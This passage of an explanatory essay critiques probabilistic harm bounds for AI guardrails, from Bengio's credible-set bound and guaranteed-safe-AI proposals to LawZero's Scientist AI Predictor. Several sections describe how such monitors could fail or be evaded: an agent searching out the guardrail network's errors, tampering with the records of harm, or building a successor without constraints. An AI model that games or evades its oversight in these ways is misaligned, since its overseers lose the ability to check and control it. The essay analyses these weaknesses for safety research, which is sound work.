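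Unlike the earlier agent, this one has bounds on how quickly it catches up with its best mentor. If L is large enough, the agent is never the first to trigger a given simple event. But the required L at least doubles with every bit in the event's description, so a 20-bit description needs an L of about a million times some unknown constant. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute the agent's decisions exactly, that it would block some benign actions, and that it might build a successor without handcuffs. Their performance result still assumes that the true environment has a nonzero prior.

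### Guaranteed safe AI

The harm bound is also part of a wider programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

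Their approach has three parts. A world model describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. In the harm bound, the world model is the posterior over theories, the safety specification is the definition of harm, and the verifier is the comparison between the highest risk in the credible set and the threshold.

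Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover Knightian uncertainty too, the kind that nobody can sensibly express as a probability. For human behaviour, they suggest listing possible behaviours without probabilities and requiring the system to be safe under each. The harm bound combines the two approaches by using probabilities to select theories and then ruling out any action that is too dangerous under even one of them.

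Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated, dangerous plans, good world models must be possible, and that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world.

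The calculation is correct, but a strong guarantee over many steps requires a very small ε. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, and someone still has to justify the value of ε. The point about dangerous plans is weaker than it seems, because an AI could accurately model what matters to its plan and still be wrong about side effects. However, all safety methods need assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

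### If none of the theories is true

The proof of the harm bound fails if the true theory isn't on the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two theories, which give heads, say, a 70% and a 30% chance. An excess of six heads makes the 70% theory 161 times as probable as the other, and an excess of six tails does the reverse. Both will keep happening, so the posterior never settles and swings between near-certainty in each of the two false theories. If heads means harm, then after an excess of six tails a credible set with α = 0.05 contains only the 30% theory, and the bound is 30% when the true risk is 50%.

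Bengio and colleagues reply that, for independent data, the argument can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the theories closest to it in KL divergence. The posterior then concentrates on those theories. But KL divergence averages over the data, so the closest theory can be badly wrong about a rare danger.

Suppose a rare context comes up once in 1,000 observations and leads to harm 60% of the time. One theory is exactly right about the common contexts but puts the risk in the rare one at 1%. A second theory is right about the rare context but puts the probability of an everyday outcome at 50% when it is actually 55%. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.0021 per observation for the first theory and 0.0050 for the second. After 10,000 observations, the odds would typically favour the first theory by more than a trillion to one, even though the data would include about six cases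 of harm. The second theory would then have too little posterior weight to raise the bound, which would be 1% in the rare context.

Statisticians have studied this problem without reference to AI. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally can't fix a bad set of models. A 95% credible interval may then no longer contain the best available parameter value 95% of the time. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, point out that with large samples the posterior concentrates around a single best-fitting model. Its uncertainty disappears even though the model is wrong, so the credible set shrinks when it should stay wide.

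The posterior may not even concentrate on the closest theory. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to data in which half the points had random x values and y values scattered around zero, and the other half lay exactly at x = 0 and y = 0. The best prediction is a flat line at zero, which was among the models and had a substantial prior. But the models wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, which was enough to make the posterior favour increasingly complicated curves as the data grew, and these predicted badly.

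Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, which weakens the evidence:

new posterior ∝ prior × p(D | model)^η

Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses the exponent η from the data. In one example it chose about 0.4, which turns odds of 1,000 to 1 into 16 to 1, and the predictions became much better. The same exponent would still leave odds of over 100,000 to 1 against the wary theory. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether real data cause similar failures.

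### A prior wide enough to contain the truth

The other way to defend realizability is to make the list of theories enormous. In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests treating theories as computer programs of any length, with a prior that halves for every extra bit. The list would then include any explanation a person could conceive of. He gave a similar answer at his 2023 talk, when an audience member asked how to keep the prior from giving the truth zero probability.

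This makes realizability much more plausible but the bound much less useful, because α has to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

| Length of the true theory | Prior | α for 95% confidence must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 20 bits | 0.000001 | 0.00000005 |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻³² |

The ten-bit row corresponds to the bandit, where very small values of α already blocked almost every action. With a 100-bit theory, the credible set could include a great many far-fetched theories, and some would probably predict disaster from any useful action. To choose α, the developer also has to know a lower limit on the true theory's prior, and no data can confirm that limit.

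In the 2023 talk, Bengio proposed a partial solution with a weaker aim, to include every theory that humans have produced. A theory that people have already written down needs only a short description, such as its position in an encyclopedia, and twenty bits are enough to pick one out of a million. An action that passed the check could still be very dangerous, but no existing human theory would have predicted the danger.

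Cohen and Hutter argue that the small prior matters less than it appears to, because the agent could first watch a mentor and use the resulting posterior as its prior. If this raised the true theory's probability to 50%, any α below 0.025 would give 95% confidence. But the agent can't use safe demonstrations to distinguish between theories that disagree only about dangers the mentor avoids. If 99 false theories match the truth on everything the mentor does and start with the same prior as the true theory, watching the mentor can never raise the true theory's probability above 1%.

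The list also has to be countable, meaning that someone could number the theories one by one. If a theory has a parameter that can take any value in a continuous range, as a neural network's weights can in principle, each exact value usually has a prior of zero, and the bound doesn't apply. Rounding the parameters makes the list countable but leaves each theory with an extremely small prior. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, much as people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without modelling the whole world.

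### What counts as harm

The bound treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. An explosion is easy to define this way, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that harmful advice from a chatbot would be hard to define, because the effects of advice depend on so many facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest describing harm in ordinary language and letting the posterior cover several interpretations. An action would then be blocked if it were too risky under any interpretation in the credible set. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper on the same programme, adds that people should decide what counts as harm because it is a question of values.

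An agent might also interfere with the records. One theory could predict that harm appears in the data whenever it occurs, and another that it appears whenever the recording system registers it. The two theories make the same predictions while the system works, so data collected during that time can't distinguish them. If someone disables the system, the new data will support the theory about records over the theory about real harm.

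If α is small enough, both theories probably stay in the credible set until the first failure. The guardrail could then prevent that failure if the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful. If the tampering succeeds once, the evidence begins to count against that theory.

### From 1,024 theories to the real world

With 100 hidden features instead of ten, the bandit would have about 10³⁰ theories, too many to check one by one. The guardrail would also have to search for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm before every action. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also give no limit on how much the bound may overestimate harm, but suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

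Bengio plans to train a neural network to estimate the necessary probabilities. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he argues that more computation could bring these estimates closer to the exact posterior, without unlimited data. If so, more computation would make the guardrail safer.

If the approximation errs by giving a false theory too much probability, the guardrail may only become too cautious. Bengio considers it much more dangerous for the network to miss a plausible theory, because the system could then make a confident but wrong estimate of harm. Drawing more theories from the same network would rarely reveal the gap, since the network gives the missing theory almost no probability. He proposes searching more widely during training and making sure that the theories the network covers include those in the scientific literature. The agent that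 proposes actions could learn to find cases in which the network underestimates the risk.

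## Scientist AI: a trained network in place of the posterior

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is working on a network of this kind as part of a system called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, would take a statement in ordinary language and estimate the posterior probability that it is true. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm.

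According to The Logic, LawZero started with US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) writes that the money will go towards a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

The system is at an early stage. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and its main technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reports no experiments. LawZero has published experiments on existing language models, but these don't test the Predictor. In one of them, researchers disturbed the models' internal activity on a single sentence, and the models could identify which sentence it was.

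### Probabilities for statements

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might return 5% for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". This is supposed to be an estimate of the probability that the statement is true. A language model's token probabilities instead describe what people are likely to write, so a popular falsehood can have a high probability.

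LawZero would sort the training text into facts and claims. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else is recorded as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. Whether the claim is true remains a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true.

Suppose a compound has a 10% prior probability of being toxic, and a typical source would call it toxic 80% of the time if it is and 20% if it isn't. One report that it is toxic raises the probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, and a second independent report raises it to 64%. If the second source just copied the first, the probability stays at 31%. A system that took the first report as fact would assign a probability of 100% after that report alone.

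The target is a posterior over causal models of the world, written as computer programs, with shorter programs given higher prior probability. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly from everything people have written. As with the harm bound, at least one of the models must be correct. A second network, the Explainer, would suggest hidden facts relevant to a query, and the Predictor could average its answers over several sets of these facts.

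*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the network matches the posterior on every query. Bengio's team doesn't yet provide a complete algorithm for sorting the text, and has to assume that the network will interpret factual statements correctly in fields where nearly all the data are people's claims.

### Epistemic caution

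The paper's main result about uncertainty concerns confident errors. Write Q for the network's probability and P for the posterior probability. For a chosen number ρ between 0 and 1, a query is a failure if:

Q > 1 − ρ/2 and P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 and P > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the network fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%.

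| Network | Posterior | Failure at ρ = 0.1? | Failure at ρ = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 80% | Yes | No |
| 97% | 92% | No | No |
| 94% | 50% | No | No |
| 2% | 30% | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | 5% | No | Yes |

In the third row, the network is badly wrong but not confident enough to count as a failure at either setting, though it would count at ρ = 0.2. In the last row, the network underestimates the probability by a factor of 50, which counts as a failure only at the smaller ρ. A guardrail that has to distinguish a 0.1% risk of harm from a 5% risk therefore needs a small ρ.

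A network is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the queries that the system receives in use tends to zero as training continues.

### The proof and its assumption

The proof has three steps:

1. In every failure, the network and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2. For instance, if Q is above 0.95 and P is below 0.90, the gap is more than 0.05.
2. Assume that the network converges to the posterior. This means that there is an error margin δ that shrinks to zero during training, and that the share of queries with an error larger than δ also shrinks to zero.
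3. Once δ is below ρ/2, every failure is among the queries with an error larger than δ. The share of failures therefore shrinks to zero too.

If 1% of queries have errors of more than five percentage points, at most 1% can be failures at ρ = 0.1. The argument is correct, but it relies almost entirely on the second step, which assumes that the network becomes accurate on nearly all queries. It follows that the network rarely makes one particular kind of large error. The same proof would apply to any estimator that converged to its target.

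Only the posterior minimises the training objective, which gives some reason to expect convergence but doesn't guarantee that training reaches that minimum. The networks in the eye-scan studies also had sensible objectives, and their uncertainty estimates still failed on scans from India. The convergence assumption also gives no rate, so a developer can't use it to decide how much training is enough.

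### Rare queries and queries that an agent seeks out

Bengio's team says that a network with finite training may remain overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when tested under new conditions.

If training has reduced failures to one query in 10,000 and dangerous queries are equally rare, the network could be overconfident on every dangerous query. Of a million actions checked in a day, about 100 would be dangerous, and a guardrail that relied on the network might let them all through. Further training helps only once it makes failures rarer than dangerous queries.

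An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept makes this worse, because its search tends to find the network's errors, as happens with reward models. The result, which applies to any queries the system receives, can formally cover the agent's queries, but the convergence assumption then requires the network to be accurate on the actions the agent selects. If the agent also adapts to each new version of the network, no fixed distribution describes its queries.

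The credible-set bound doesn't have this weakness, because it covers all actions at once, but it requires the exact posterior. Replacing the posterior with a network makes the method usable, but the guarantee then covers most queries instead of all of them.

The design partly addresses rarity by giving queries about harm a minimum weight in training. They could make up 10% of the training queries even if they were only one in 10,000 queries in use. That should reduce the network's average error on them, but a rare kind of harm could still be a tiny part of that 10%. The paper does not cover deliberate attacks on the guardrail.

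### Network, posterior and truth

A network that matches the posterior perfectly can still be wrong about the world. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of causing harm, but the data contain little evidence of the danger, so the posterior probability of harm is only 2%. A network that also estimates 2% makes no error by the standard of epistemic caution. It would fail that standard if it estimated 2% when the posterior probability was 40%.

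More computation can bring the network closer to the posterior, but bringing the posterior closer to the truth requires better data or a better prior. The paper's results concern the gap between the network and the posterior. Bengio's team describes the posterior as what one can reasonably anticipate from the available information, and says that the theorems don't settle whether it captures the relevant hazards. The team calls the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the set of models and the data, and not on the effects of giving those answers, so an honest answer can still be false.

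The paper also requires future events to follow the same causal laws as past ones, which is reasonable for physics. For a new technology or a new kind of AI agent, the right law may be among the candidates while the data contain almost no evidence about it. The posterior should then be uncertain, and a good approximation would be uncertain too. However, this depends on the prior, since the infinitely wide ReLU networks discussed earlier had exact posteriors that were confident in places without data.

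### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it doesn't. Designers specify the harmful event in ordinary language. The comparison uses log odds, where a probability p has log odds of ln(p/(1 − p)):

rise = log odds of harm if released − log odds of harm if withheld

Negative values count as zero. If the rise is at least α, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol. Here α is a threshold on risk, not the cut-off for the credible set in the harm bound.

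LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. The system withholds the answer because of the estimated risk of harm, not because of the Predictor's uncertainty about whether the steps would work.

Because the threshold is in log odds, it limits the relative increase in the odds of harm. The next table uses α = 0.69, which allows any release that less than doubles those odds.

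| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Rise in log odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.10 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 0.1% | 30% | 6.06 | Withhold |
| 20% | 30% | 0.54 | Release |

The guardrail blocks an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the second row but allows one of 10 points in the last. It allows larger increases in the probability of harm when the harm is already likely than when it would otherwise be very unlikely. Designers who care about the number of people harmed might sometimes want the opposite.

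The Predictor estimates an average over theories, so a single theory that predicts disaster has no veto, as it would in the credible set.

Designers can lower the threshold to allow for errors in the network. To keep the posterior risk below 5% when the network's error is at most two percentage points, they can require an estimate below 3%. But they need to know how large the error can be, and the team leaves measuring it to future work. An error of two points would also be too large for a harm whose probability should stay below 0.1%.

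Abstention also has to be safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice, and notes that an agent would need a safe default action instead. Stopped robotaxis have blocked emergency crews, so stopping isn't always a safe default for them.

Because small risks can add up over many releases, the paper also sets a second limit, A, on the total rise in log odds over the whole period of use.

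### What the safety theorem bounds

The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous network. A network is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of harm by more than A, compared with a system that always abstains. This definition uses the posterior's probabilities, which may differ from the true ones.

Training is partly random because it starts from random weights and takes examples in random order. To analyse it, the team groups possible networks by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. The theorem holds at every stage of training:

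probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any of these groups before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share in any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound only says that the probability is at most 100%, which is true of any probability.

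The proof is short. No group starts with a dangerous share above R, and training multiplies that share by at most C. The overall probability is an average over the groups, so it can't exceed C × R. This bound is useful only if C and R are small, and the paper offers arguments for this but no measurements.

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. LawZero illustrates the danger of such a reward with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. Without that reward, training would not directly favour dangerous networks. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that lowers the loss or makes a network easier for training to reach.

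### Ten thousand errors or one

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot slowly harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each, and its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of networks misjudge any given message and the errors are independent, the share of networks that misjudge all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

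The team calls these numbers illustrative and says the theorem doesn't assume independence. But R may not be small without near-independence. A network that had never learned to recognise slow manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share of such networks could be as high as 1%. Reward models with the same pretraining shared errors in this way.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, which treats a network's errors on a set of queries as a direction in a space with one dimension per query. If 100 of 10,000 queries matter for a particular harm and all directions are equally likely, those 100 account for 1% of the squared error on average. If a network is dangerous only when they account for at least 5%, the appendix's formula puts the share of dangerous networks below about 2 × 10^−90.

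That tiny number depends on assuming that errors are spread evenly. If the 100 dangerous queries were harder to learn and accounted for 5% of the squared error on average, roughly half of the networks could be dangerous. The paper acknowledges that the bound can collapse if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions that the loss barely penalises. Such errors are likely on rare queries, because these have little influence on an average loss.

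The argument also gives little protection against harms that a single error can cause. LawZero's toxin example may be one, since releasing one answer could be enough. The theorem would still be true for such a harm, but R might be large. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, though most of the earlier cases involve such mistakes. It also excludes deliberate misuse of the Predictor.

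Finally, the posterior has to be a good enough guardrail. If using the exact posterior would raise the risk by more than A, networks that closely match it are likely to be dangerous too, and better training would make them more so. The team treats this as a separate condition that designers must check or assume for each harm. If it holds, a simpler result shows that the system becomes safe as the network converges to the posterior, whatever the value of C. The theorem adds a result for networks that have not yet come that close to the posterior.

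### How the assumptions could be tested

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". Some of those assumptions can be tested experimentally. For example, researchers could search for dangerous networks among those with similar losses, and finding many would refute the claim that R is small.

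Finding no dangerous networks would prove much less. By the zero-failure bound, testers would need to check three million independently trained networks and find none dangerous to show that training produces a dangerous one less than once in a million runs. They would also need to recognise a dangerous network, and the definition of "dangerous" relies on a posterior that nobody can compute.

The team also proposes checks that don't require the posterior, such as comparing the answers the network gives to paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. If the network puts the risk of an action at 2% in English and 20% in French, at least one answer is wrong. But the comparison can't detect an error that is the same in both languages, such as an answer of 2% when the posterior gives 20%.
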